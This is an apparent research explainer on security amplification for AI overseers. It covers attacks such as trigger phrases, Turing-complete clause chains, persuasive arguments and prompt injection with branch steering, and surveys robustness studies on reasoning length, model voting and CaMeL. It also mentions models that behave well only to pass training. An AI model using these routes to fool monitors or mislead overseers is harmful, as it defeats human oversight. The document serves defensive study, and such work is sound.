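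Even if the test found no failures, it would not quite prove that every question of this complexity is safe. A question with a 1 in 100 million chance of being picked has a 37 percent chance of never coming up in 100 million picks. The testers would need to try several times as many questions to be confident of including it, or accept a slightly lower limit on what the overseer may read.

### What the argument assumes

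Christiano derives only the minimum for µ(q), which follows from his definition of µ. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions. He needs a way of breaking questions down that always makes them simpler until they reach the safe level, so every subquestion has to leave out enough information. He gives reasons to expect this but doesn't show that it holds for all questions. He also assumes that the simplest questions are safe, which the brute-force search could partly check. Persuasive arguments and some other attacks may get through even if the group breaks them into small pieces.

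Christiano also assumes that a group behaves well if all its members do. This assumption can fail even without an attacker. One copy might ask what the user wants, and another might ask what action is best according to those wishes. Both questions sound harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a rough guess at what the user wants, even if the user would object. Christiano thinks that to avoid this, the person breaking down the questions needs both good sense and an understanding of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. He considers this an important unsolved problem.

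Christiano writes of his measure of complexity that "there's no way that this is the right definition". He expects a better one to involve breaking questions down so that any small set of subquestions is connected to a much larger set of questions. It would then rarely be possible to tell where a subquestion came from. His argument is best read as a sketch of what a proof might look like. The figure of 5 bits depends on arbitrary choices, such as having the person pick a subquestion exactly half the time.

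### What small questions leave out

An overseer that reads only small pieces of its input may be secure but not very useful. Christiano discusses translation, an example Wei Dai had raised. A translator who has learned from thousands of French sentences may be unable to explain how she translates a new one. If no copy of her can see the whole sentence, the group loses her skill and the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary.

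Christiano is willing to accept this. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", which can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of it could still work out almost anything by reasoning, and could relearn French from books and people. *Universality and security amplification* leaves open whether they could. He returned to the problem in *Towards formalizing universality*, which tries to define when a system that answers questions is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether the huge tree of people consulting people has this property.

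Wei Dai's main worry was that helpfulness might be like translation, in that much of the knowledge involved is hard to put into words and people may be able to use it only when they see the whole situation. To help someone, a person has to understand an ambiguous request, guess what the user would object to, and weigh competing considerations. An overseer that learned helpfulness in small pieces would take requests too literally and not notice its misunderstandings. If it learned in large pieces, an attacker could corrupt the people teaching it. Wei Dai therefore saw no clearly safe way to teach helpfulness.

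Christiano replied that a misunderstanding is different from working against the user. He hopes to start with a set of simple reasoning steps that never leads the system to resist correction, and to let amplification supply the missing skills later. This answers part of the objection, because a system that accepts correction can recover from many mistakes. But the system must still be competent enough to avoid a catastrophic mistake before anyone corrects it.

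Hubinger doubts that a low-bandwidth overseer could compete with systems whose input isn't restricted. If he is right, developers will be tempted to give each copy more to read, which would weaken the protection that small inputs provide. Christiano has suggested that even a high-bandwidth overseer might be made safe by training the final model to behave acceptably in the worst case, but safety would then depend on that training rather than on limiting what each copy reads.

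### Combining the filter with distillation

Amplification alone soon produces too many questions to answer. If every question is broken into 16 subquestions, the fifth level has about a million of them. Training a new model after each level avoids this, because each overseer then has to manage only one level. If the filter works, each model should also inherit fewer of the person's weaknesses than the one before.

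Filtering out weaknesses could be useful even if the models don't become more capable. Developers could use a weak but secure agent to judge plans found by a very large search, with less danger that the agent would approve a plan because it exploits a flaw in the agent.

Christiano expects this process to make a model at most as secure as the learning algorithm that trains it, because the filter doesn't remove the weaknesses that training adds. In the earlier count of weaknesses, the filter lowers s, the share that survives consultation, but doesn't directly reduce a, the number that each round adds. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that helper models will remain vulnerable and that many safety schemes will fail as a result.

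The limit matters because the distilled model, M₁, reads each sentence whole, even if the group that trained it divided up every sentence so that no copy could read a magic phrase. M₁ has learned to give the group's answers to the sentences in its training data, but on a sentence unlike any of those, it may react to a phrase that would never have affected the group. Developers could reduce this danger by using the slower group to answer important questions and keeping M₁ as its helper.

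The filter also can't protect an overseer from the model she is training. If the planner trains M₁ by reward, she has to understand its drafts well enough to notice when one is designed to mislead her. Christiano calls this informed oversight, and points out that security amplification can't replace it because distillation already depends on it. Without a planner who can grade M₁ reliably, the developers can't safely train the model that the next round of the filter would use.

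## Attacks that survive decomposition, and the search for them

Breaking a question into pieces protects the overseer from a phrase because no copy has to read the whole phrase. It protects less against an attack that works through its meaning. Suppose the contractor leaves the autumn timetable out of his bid and instead argues that steel prices are about to double, so the city will save money by signing this week. The copies can divide up the reading, but together they still have to decide whether to believe him.

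### Arguments that persuade at every level

Christiano calls an argument unreasonably compelling if it would convince an agent without being good evidence. He doesn't worry much about arguments made by other people, because he expects hearing them to make a careful listener's beliefs more accurate. He is concerned about arguments from an intelligence greater than ours, which might be able to talk people into almost any position.

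Meta-execution helps here only if the copies can judge the argument in pieces. One copy might ask whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], where each label stands for a claim it hasn't read. Other copies open the labels and check one claim each, and another reviews the list of steps. Christiano believes people can find procedures that are at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and more accurate. He regards this as an empirical question, and it can be tested without AI. Volunteers could judge some arguments whole and others in pieces, and experimenters could compare their decisions.

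By his standard, the planner has evaluated an argument badly if she would reject her evaluation once she understood how she reached it. If a colleague shows her a record of her reasoning and she sees that her steel forecast came from the contractor's supplier, she will conclude that she should not have been persuaded.

A false argument can pass this kind of review in two ways. A single step may hide something persuasive, and another round of decomposition can then treat that step as an argument in its own right. Or the sequence of steps may mislead the planner. She might then find the argument convincing, find the account of how it convinced her just as convincing, and go on approving each further account. Christiano calls this a fixed point, the mathematical term for something that an operation leaves unchanged, where the operation is examining one's own reasoning.

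A fixed point would limit how secure the agents could become. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to break the first agent, each round doubles the time, and a fixed-point argument takes ten years to find. After sixteen rounds, the attacker needs about seven and a half years. The seventeenth round would raise that to fifteen, but the attacker can find the fixed-point argument in ten years, and further rounds won't increase the time needed.

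Christiano has trouble coming up with a plausible example of a wrong argument with this property. He also isn't sure that being convinced by one would count as a weakness. If the planner still approves of her reasoning after examining it at every level, it is hard to say what was unreasonable about it. He thinks it much more likely that people won't be able to judge arguments in pieces at all and will have to read them whole.

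His doubt is weaker than it first appears, because the planner does all the reviewing with the same judgment. Suppose she trusts official statistics too much, and the contractor has found some that are out of date. She accepts his forecast because it cites them. When she reviews her reasoning, she sees that she relied on official statistics and approves of that too. Each further review ends the same way, and the city still overpays. Christiano himself defines bad behaviour roughly as failing to do what people want, so an attack that reliably produces such results should count even if the planner endorses every step. Evidence from outside her reasoning, such as last month's actual steel prices, would expose the attack.

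### Intuitions with no parts

Eventually a person runs out of reasons to give, since they may answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to say how. The planner might look at a drawing of a station entrance and feel that passengers would avoid it at night. If an intuition like this is badly wrong in certain cases, an attacker can try to make the decision depend on one of them. Christiano gives the example of a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally.

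He suggests several precautions that leave the intuition intact. The group can ask the question many times with varied details, examine it in abstract terms for signs that intuition is unreliable there, and compare the answer with reactions to similar questions. It can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence rather than as the decision. Suppose the planner sees twenty drawings of the entrance with different lighting, weather and colours. If she dislikes nineteen of them, her objection probably concerns the entrance. If she dislikes only the three with a red sign, the contractor's rival may have chosen the sign to provoke that reaction.

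These precautions filter out attacks that depend on one presentation. They don't help if the core intuition is wrong, because all twenty drawings would then produce the same mistake. Christiano again questions whether anyone could call the intuition a weakness if it survived every test. But the tests consist of the agent's other judgments, and treating a reaction as one piece of evidence helps only if there is other evidence to weigh it against.

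### Harmless steps, harmful program

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 of it to a commenter named eric_langlois for an argument that security amplification is probably harder than it looks.

The argument uses the idea of a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape according to a table of rules. With enough tape and time, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing complete if it can imitate every such machine, and Langlois pointed out that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete. One label could stand for the contents of the tape and another for the machine's current position. Each copy would carry out a single step, such as "the symbol is 1, so write 0 and move left". That step looks the same whether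 the program is adding up construction costs or writing an argument for bankrupting the city.

An attacker could therefore control the group's answer without corrupting any of the copies. A long contract already contains instructions like "if the sum in clause 14 exceeds the sum in clause 9, apply clause 22". A contractor could arrange hundreds of such clauses so that following them amounts to running a program he has written. Each copy would read one clause and apply it correctly, and the group's answer would be whatever the program produces.

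Langlois distinguished the framework from the agents that people build with it. Copies that could run any program won't necessarily run one just because it appears in their input. But he suspected that any group able to answer general questions would be Turing complete, because computing systems easily become Turing complete by accident. Gwern Branwen collects many examples in *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* and warns that attackers can rebuild a system's own parts into what security researchers call a "weird machine". One of Langlois's examples is return-oriented programming, a way to attack software without adding code to it. The attacker gains some control over the order in which fragments of the existing program run, and strings them together into a new program.

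William Saunders added that developers might have to accept Turing completeness and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, giving each copy less to read could make the system as a whole less secure, even though each copy would be more secure. Someone who read the whole contract might notice that its clauses form a loop, but a copy that sees only clause 14 could not.

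Christiano's replies to Langlois in the thread address a second point, about distillation, but not this one. Two features of his original proposal might help. First, the copies share a limited budget of operations. But a budget of a billion still leaves room for a substantial program, and Langlois had already observed that a resource limit doesn't stop an attacker from running code of his choice. Second, the copies behave partly at random, which could disrupt a long program. If each step had a 99.9 percent chance of running as the attacker intended, a program of 10,000 steps would finish correctly only about once in 22,000 attempts. But honest calculations also need many correct steps, and if the developers use voting to make those reliable, they make the contractor's program reliable too.

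A more direct defence would be for the copies to describe the contract rather than obey it. A copy would report that clause 14 contains a conditional instruction, but would not carry it out. This seems sensible for an instruction to approve the bid. It is harder to apply when the planner needs to know what the city would pay, because working out the price means following the clauses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related difficulty in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He asked how copies that each work for only a short time could solve very hard problems, unless they were operating a Turing machine that ran some other advanced AI. The copies' good intentions would then be little evidence about the intentions of the AI they were running. The dangerous program would come from the group's own attempt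 to be capable, not from an attacker.

### Well-behaved members, badly behaved groups

A group can also misbehave because of ideas that spread within it. Christiano worries that some patterns of behaviour will be better at getting copies to repeat them, and that a group will unintentionally select for those patterns. Suppose a copy tells three others, "Check this result, and ask three more copies to do the same." The request is reasonable, but it reaches 59,049 copies in the tenth round. A version that also discourages questions might spread further. Christiano fears that such patterns could eventually act as powerful agents with goals of their own. Another critic in the prize thread imagined an attacker planting the right ideas in a few assistants and causing a communist revolution many rounds later.

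Christiano thinks that filtering whole groups, as well as their members, can probably deal with these patterns. But he finds the problem complicated and confusing, and says researchers lack the tools to analyse it. Interest has since faded. A later reader of his proposal searched the forum LessWrong and found one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. Another replied that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy from well-behaved agents, which wouldn't necessarily make the bureaucracy behave well.

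More ordinary mistakes come from dividing a task badly. Suppose the planner splits the cost of design B into construction, upkeep and disruption, but omits the price of land. All three subanswers are correct, but the total is too low, and M₁ learns to leave land out. A contractor who notices can shift his charges into the price of land. Decomposition introduced this weakness, since nobody in the group misbehaved and nothing in the first model caused it.

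One entrant in the prize contest argued that hidden errors of this type multiply. Voting and checking will probably remove an error the overseer can recognise, but one it can't recognise goes into the next model. The next overseer then consults thousands of copies of that model on different questions. The missing land might distort rents in one answer and compensation for homeowners in another, and the errors may look unrelated by the time someone notices them.

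Decomposition may lower the share of weaknesses that survives consultation while raising the number of new ones. Suppose, using the earlier count, that finer decomposition cuts the inherited share from 40 percent to 10 percent but raises the number of new weaknesses per round from six to twelve. The total then settles at 12/(1 − 0.1), or about 13, instead of 6/(1 − 0.4), or 10. The model ends up with more weaknesses overall, even though the filter removes most of the inherited ones.

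### What the group can no longer do

Wei Dai's translation example shows that the group can also lose its skill when a task is split into small pieces. In Christiano's account, the copies might translate a sentence by asking questions such as whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, what it could mean, and which rule of grammar could have produced it. Each question is small enough to be safe and is useful to answer, but the answers leave out whatever a translator knows and can't put into words.

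Wei Dai asked how such a group could match the best machine translators, which are neural networks trained on pairs of sentences. He could think of only one way, which was for each copy to act as a "human transistor", doing a small piece of the network's arithmetic without using its own knowledge of French. The group would then translate as well as the network, but it would also have the network's weaknesses, because it would be running the same calculation. Another critic made a similar point about copies that each imitate a single logic gate, noting that safe components don't necessarily make a safe system.

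Christiano's defence is that he set out to make safe versions of particular training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, rather than to match every kind of AI. He regards copying human expertise as a separate problem. To a critic in the prize thread this looked like cheating, because a rival developer will use whatever works. The critic argued that if breaking tasks down makes a system safe and reading them whole makes it competitive, the scheme can offer safety or competitiveness but not both.

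The thread then turned to creative insight, in which a solution occurs to someone after months of thought and she can't say where it came from. Christiano argued that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification from a small set of basic skills can too. He compared it to AlphaZero, which explores a small part of a game's possible continuations, learns to predict the result of that exploration, and uses the prediction to explore further next time.

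To test this reply, suppose the overseer wants a string of zeros and ones that meets a condition that depends on a second string, t. M₁ can solve this puzzle for ten digits. It has learned that the first digit of the answer is nearly always 1 if t contains an odd number of ones, which halves its work. To solve the puzzle for eleven digits, the overseer asks M₁ to complete a string that starts with 0, and then one that starts with 1. Both requests already fix the first digit, so M₁'s shortcut saves no work, and the overseer can't look inside M₁ to find out what the shortcut was.

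One participant suggested first asking M₁ how likely a search that starts with 0 is to succeed. M₁ could learn to answer this quickly, and the overseer would try the more promising branch first. That shortens the average search, though not the longest one. The critic replied that a shortcut might take a less convenient form, such as a procedure for listing good guesses. The participant answered that the overseer doesn't need every shortcut, only enough to keep solving larger problems, but conceded that learning them imperfectly might make the system less safe. This matters for security because the shortcuts recover some of the lost ability in a form that nobody can inspect, where a weakness could go unnoticed.

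Christiano's impoverished overseer assumes that a limited set of simple answers is enough. He describes it as a giant lookup table of human responses to simple questions, which a system consults repeatedly until it can handle problems of any difficulty. Researchers haven't found such a table or shown that one exists. If amplification works well, Christiano thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that it will use a set of basic reasoning steps that people understand. Otherwise, he expects it to use a messy set learned from humans.

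Wei Dai doubts that the impoverished overseer would be worth having. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), part of the discussion that won him $5,000 of the prize, he notes that while the overseer relearned its lost skills, its copies would contribute little except the ability to follow literal instructions. He asks what advantage this has over ordinary machine learning. Christiano called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work. Wei Dai also asked whether anything short of building such a system could settle the matter, and Christiano suspected that clear results would take a great deal of amplification.

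These losses may be part of the reason Christiano now says meta-execution can't work on its own, but he doesn't explain why in his note. In the prize thread, he says an earlier comment had ruled out some lines of argument and made him lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. Neither remark mentions Turing completeness or translation, so any link to a particular objection is a guess.

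### Finding weaknesses and training them away

Besides relying on decomposition, developers can filter weaknesses out of M₁ by searching for them. They train M₁, use the amplified overseer to look for inputs on which it behaves badly, and then train it further on good answers to those inputs. This search can catch flaws that decomposition misses, including those that distillation adds.

Hubinger's 2020 overview includes a version of iterated amplification called intermittent oversight. While a model M learns to imitate Amp(M), the amplified system periodically tests M's answers and uses tools to inspect its network. His main concern is a model that behaves well only to get through training, since its answers could look perfect until people relied on it. The overview also discusses relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker can describe a type of situation instead of producing a complete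 input. The overseer then estimates from M's internal workings how likely M is to behave unacceptably in that situation. This matters when nobody can construct the trigger in advance, as with a model that misbehaves only after reading next year's newspapers.

The idea has lasted longer than meta-execution. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names amplified oversight and robust training as two ways of building an aligned model. It adds monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway.

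An overseer can aim its tests at likely triggers instead of testing random bids. If it found triggers 1,000 times as often as by chance, 10,000 tests would almost certainly include a phrase that appears in one bid in a million. That rate is the top of Christiano's range for human testers.

The overseer can also notice an error without knowing the right answer. It can give M₁ the same bid with and without a sentence about the autumn timetable. If the estimate drops from $1 billion to $730 million, at least one figure must be wrong, because the sentence has no bearing on the cost. In the prize thread, a participant suggested a similar check on the group's own work, in which the overseer would have its copies solve a problem in several ways and treat any disagreement as a sign of danger.

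Christiano hopes that a smarter agent will be able to recognise the worst failures. He accepts that the model may misjudge what the user wants, as long as it treats its judgment as provisional and takes no irreversible action based on it. He also hopes that models can easily learn never to make a catastrophic mistake, and that some combination of techniques will teach them. He adds that this "might well be the diciest part of the scheme".

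### An inspector with the same blind spots

Much of the overseer's extra ability comes from copies of the model it is inspecting, or of that model's predecessor. The overseer has more time than M₁ and can ask more questions, but those copies may fail on the same inputs as M₁. If the planner asks M₀ whether M₁'s low estimate is plausible and mentions the autumn timetable in her question, M₀'s answer will be yes.

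Repeating the search doesn't solve this problem. Suppose M₁ has 100 weaknesses, the overseer shares 20 of them and can't recognise them, and each search finds and removes 90 percent of the others that remain. The first search leaves 28 weaknesses, the second leaves about 21, and further searches bring the number closer to 20 but never below it. On the third search, the overseer finds fewer than one new weakness on average. The developers could easily mistake this for success, although a fifth of the original weaknesses remain.

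The second filter can even restore a weakness that had disappeared. Suppose M₁ starts from fresh weights, doesn't react to the autumn timetable, and gives a sound estimate of $1 billion for the contractor's bid. The overseer relies on M₀, which estimates $730 million, so it records M₁'s answer as a failure and trains M₁ to give the lower figure. The search for weaknesses has then given M₁ one that it hadn't inherited through copying, because the overseer still consults M₀. An automated attacker makes this more likely if its reward depends on the overseer's verdict, since it earns as much for a good answer that the overseer wrongly rejects as for a bad one.

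Comparing answers with and without a suspicious sentence avoids some of these errors, because it doesn't rely on M₀'s estimate of the cost. But someone has to think of testing that sentence. The contractor needs only one phrase that the overseer never tried, and he can look for it after the developers have finished testing, perhaps with a better model's help.

In an online discussion of this kind of oversight, one researcher argued that an amplified version of some earlier model can always oversee the current one. Another objected that the first models and their overseers are both fairly weak, so the training process itself might defeat them. The first researcher accepted that early models would need a person with tools good enough to understand simple networks without a model's help. After that, each safe model would help check the next. If each of twenty generations has a serious flaw,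 and each inspection has a 99 percent chance of catching it, the chance that every inspection succeeds is about 82 percent.

Later generations also produce questions that nobody foresaw when the developers tested the earlier ones. The developers may have tested M₁ on transit bids, but a more capable overseer may consult it about a regional railway's debts. A critic in *Prize for probable problems* pointed out that testers can't sample questions that don't exist yet. He thought that every level would have to recognise unfamiliar questions reliably, and that a strong system might exploit the weaknesses of earlier levels to win their approval. Christiano replied that overseers mostly deal with unfamiliar questions by breaking them into simpler, more familiar ones, rather than by handing them down to weaker models. He agreed, though, that the scheme needs a guarantee about questions nobody can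 sample, which he considered hard but significantly easier than the whole problem of making AI safe.

Even when the overseer finds a weakness, retraining may fix only the examples it found. M₁ might learn to ignore "autumn timetable" but still react to "autumn schedule". Go programs that developers had repeatedly retrained against known attacks still lost to new ones.

An inspector from outside the series would share fewer of M₁'s blind spots. FAR.AI's attack on KataGo rarely beat separately trained programs, which suggests that many weaknesses are specific to one model. The developers could have a differently trained model propose attacks and judge the answers. They could also give the planner facts that don't come from any model, such as the actual costs of past projects. Both measures are expensive, and the second becomes harder as the series moves to tasks that nobody has done before.

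It is harder to decide how much an inspector should read. The phrase that affects M₁ may also affect an inspector that reads the contractor's whole bid. An inspector that reads one clause at a time is safer from the phrase but can't detect that the clauses together form a program. The developers could use both kinds of inspector and examine every bid on which the two disagree, but they would have to read many harmless bids by hand.

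## Experiments on whether an amplified system is harder to attack than its parts

Researchers could measure how many weaknesses survive consultation by collecting attacks that work on a model and trying each one on a system built from it. The share that still work is s. Hardly anyone has run this test on an overseer like the planner's. But developers already strengthen language models by letting one think for longer, asking several models the same question, or dividing a task so that the model in charge never reads untrusted text. Each method resembles amplification in some way, and researchers have tested how far each can be trusted.

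### Longer thinking

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can adjust how much it writes. Writing more steps makes the same model slower but usually more capable, so longer thinking is a simple kind of amplification.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. In one set of tests, the model received an arithmetic problem, a block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer, or multiply it by 7. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote an attack, received feedback on how it had failed, and tried again up to 25 times. The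 researchers also attacked the model by tuning the numbers that represent words inside it, which an ordinary user can't do.

The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist any of these attacks. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate usually fell as the model thought for longer, often to nearly zero. The same happened with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. However, when the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, the success rate initially rose as the model thought a little more. The researchers believe that a model that barely thinks can't follow the attacker's instructions, much as a poor copy of the planner might ignore a threat.

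Another of their experiments comes closest to measuring s. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level was in use. They found 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tried every prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts found at other levels.

| Thinking level | Share of attacks from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
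|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

All 80 prompts tried at level 5 came from versions of the model that thought less, and about 15 of them still worked, which suggests an s of roughly 0.19. This estimate is uncertain because only 36 percent of the prompts taken from versions that thought longer also beat the level 1 version, which thought least. If thinking time were all that mattered, nearly all of them should have. Some prompts may have worked the first time by luck. If a prompt repeated at its own level works only half the time, for example, a 19 percent success rate at level 5 means that the extra thinking stopped about 62 percent of the attacks rather than 81 percent. The table has no figure for such repeats.

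The testers needed about twice as many attempts at level 5 as at level 1. This is consistent with Christiano's hope that each round of amplification will multiply the difficulty of an attack. But 23 attempts are not many, and the experiment covers only one round.

Longer thinking didn't protect the models against every attack. When a second language model reworded requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking tested. Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules, since some of the answers their automatic grader marked as harmful didn't clearly break any policy. Longer thinking can help a model apply a clear rule but can't supply a missing one, which is a problem for the transit decision, where the planner has to weigh values she may never have stated.

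Attackers can also try to make a model think less. One prompt did this to o1-mini, which made it easier to attack, but the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. More thinking did not always help, however. Within every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. The researchers suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

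In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 openly available models, with reasoning lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35 percent of planted instructions at the shortest length and about 75 percent at the longest. It had been explicitly told not to follow such instructions, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to notice that this rule applied. Longer reasoning made little difference against openly harmful requests, as OpenAI had also found.

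The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. At 100 tokens, about 90 percent of one model's reasoning was free of the attacker's instructions. At 16,000 tokens, less than 20 percent was. Each token is another chance to write something harmful. If that chance is always at least p, the probability that L tokens include something harmful is at least

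1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

A bad intermediate step does little damage if nothing acts on it. But when the researchers let models issue commands to simulated software while reasoning, longer reasoning led to more unsafe commands, and one model's resistance fell from 100 percent to about 87 percent. An amplified overseer is in a similar position because its intermediate steps are messages that other copies act on.

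*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra thinking helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data, which may explain some of the variation between models. In experiments, extra thinking helped most in models that were already robust. Christiano's proposal similarly requires the first agent to be fairly secure. If the pattern holds for amplification generally, developers can't start with a weak M₀ and expect later rounds to make the system robust.

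Results from 2026 are just as mixed. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), high reasoning effort completely defeated the attack on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On Google's Gemma 4 26B, more than 1,600 tokens of reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 98.8 to 76.3 percent, and several other models did worse. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write prompt injections by practising on a series of OpenAI models that ended with GPT-5.6-Terra. Its attacks succeeded 19.4 percent of the time when GPT-5.6-Terra used low reasoning effort and 17.6 percent when it used high effort. With ten tries, the attacker's success rate at high effort was 43.6 percent. The improvement from extra reasoning is far smaller than in OpenAI's test with human attackers. The targets and tasks differ too, but an attacker that has practised on a model may well find weaknesses that extra reasoning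 doesn't remove.

### More models

The autumn timetable will mislead all ten copies of M₀, but the planner could consult models from different companies instead. Their mistakes might cancel out if they had little in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested majority voting with nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models were right about 68 percent of the time on average. If they had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent.

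Kohli converts this shortfall into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For these nine models φ was 0.391, so n = 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

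All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Keeping only the best model from each developer didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some pairs were ambiguous, so the most common human answer isn't always right. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six, so people apparently share mistakes too, but fewer than the models do.

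Other studies also found that models tend to share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

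A shared weakness can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose nine judges assess bids, and each misjudges 10 percent of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about one bid in 1,100. Suppose instead that 4 percent of bids contain something that fools all nine, and that each judge also errs independently on 6.25 percent of the others. Each judge is still wrong on 10 percent of bids, so testing them one at a time would reveal no difference, but the majority is wrong on one bid in 25. Adding ninety more judges with the same weakness would leave that figure almost unchanged.

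The 4 percent applies to ordinary bids. A contractor who knows what fools all nine judges can put it in a bid and win the vote every time.

Models may also share more errors as they improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the trend continues, outside models may provide a less independent check on a late generation than on an early one.

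Kim and colleagues also had models grade each other. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. This problem is more serious in training, because a model trained against a flawed automated judge can learn to exploit the flaw.

These voting studies count errors on ordinary questions, so they don't measure s directly. Two models that misread the same ambiguous sentence might still respond differently to an attacker's phrase. The shared errors do show that having different makers is weak evidence that two models fail independently. Before relying on a panel, developers would have to test every member against known attacks.

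### Keeping untrusted text from the planning model

Another approach is to stop the attack from reaching the part of the system that makes decisions. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). It builds on Simon Willison's idea of splitting an assistant between two language models.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program of steps, such as opening a file or sending a message. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second, quarantined model reads it and returns a result. The quarantined model can't use any tools, and the planning model never receives its results. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block a step that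 would send private data to the wrong person.

Suppose the planner asks such a system to extract the price from each bid and email her the lowest. A contractor might hide an instruction in his bid to forward his rivals' prices to him. The instruction can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the bid. But the contractor can still write "autumn timetable" in his bid, and if the phrase makes the quarantined model report a low price, the program will select his bid. So s is close to zero for attacks that need a new action, but may be close to one for attacks that only need a wrong answer. A filter that always misses the same kind of weakness can let that kind accumulate, as in the earlier count of weaknesses.

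CaMeL resembles meta-execution in one respect: the part that chooses the actions refers to the input by name, without reading it. But CaMeL was designed to prevent prompt injection, not to test Christiano's proposal. Its quarantined model may read the contractor's whole bid at once, which meta-execution would forbid.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, about half of which were fallbacks that a given run never used. Planted instructions still couldn't add actions, but an attacker could show the screen-reading model something false to choose which prepared branch the program took, which the researchers call branch steering. In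 one demonstration, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the assistant to a malicious website.

One attempted defense against branch steering had a different company's model check what the first model reported. The check failed when an altered image deceived both models. Broadening it to catch more attacks also blocked much legitimate work. This test bears more directly on attacks than the voting studies do.

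The protection also makes the system less capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the test tasks without it. With the protected design, it completed 31 of those 109 on the first try and 62 within five tries. Achieving the second result in practice would require somebody to tell which of the five attempts succeeded.

On AgentDojo, a set of simpler office tasks with planted instructions, the loss in performance depends on which protections developers turn on. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL completed only half as many banking tasks when its rules about data were active. They also found gaps in those rules. Suppose a program starts with the note "budget above $1 billion" and corrects it only if the secret budget is lower. If the budget is higher, the correction never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the note as secret, even though it reveals that the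 budget is above $1 billion.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement with machine-checked proofs of how it tracks data. On the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without the rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) drops the split between planning and quarantined models and tracks permissions instead. It blocked every AgentDojo attack except one, in which the assistant booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. Neither system can correct a false price in the data it reads.

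### When protected agents consult each other

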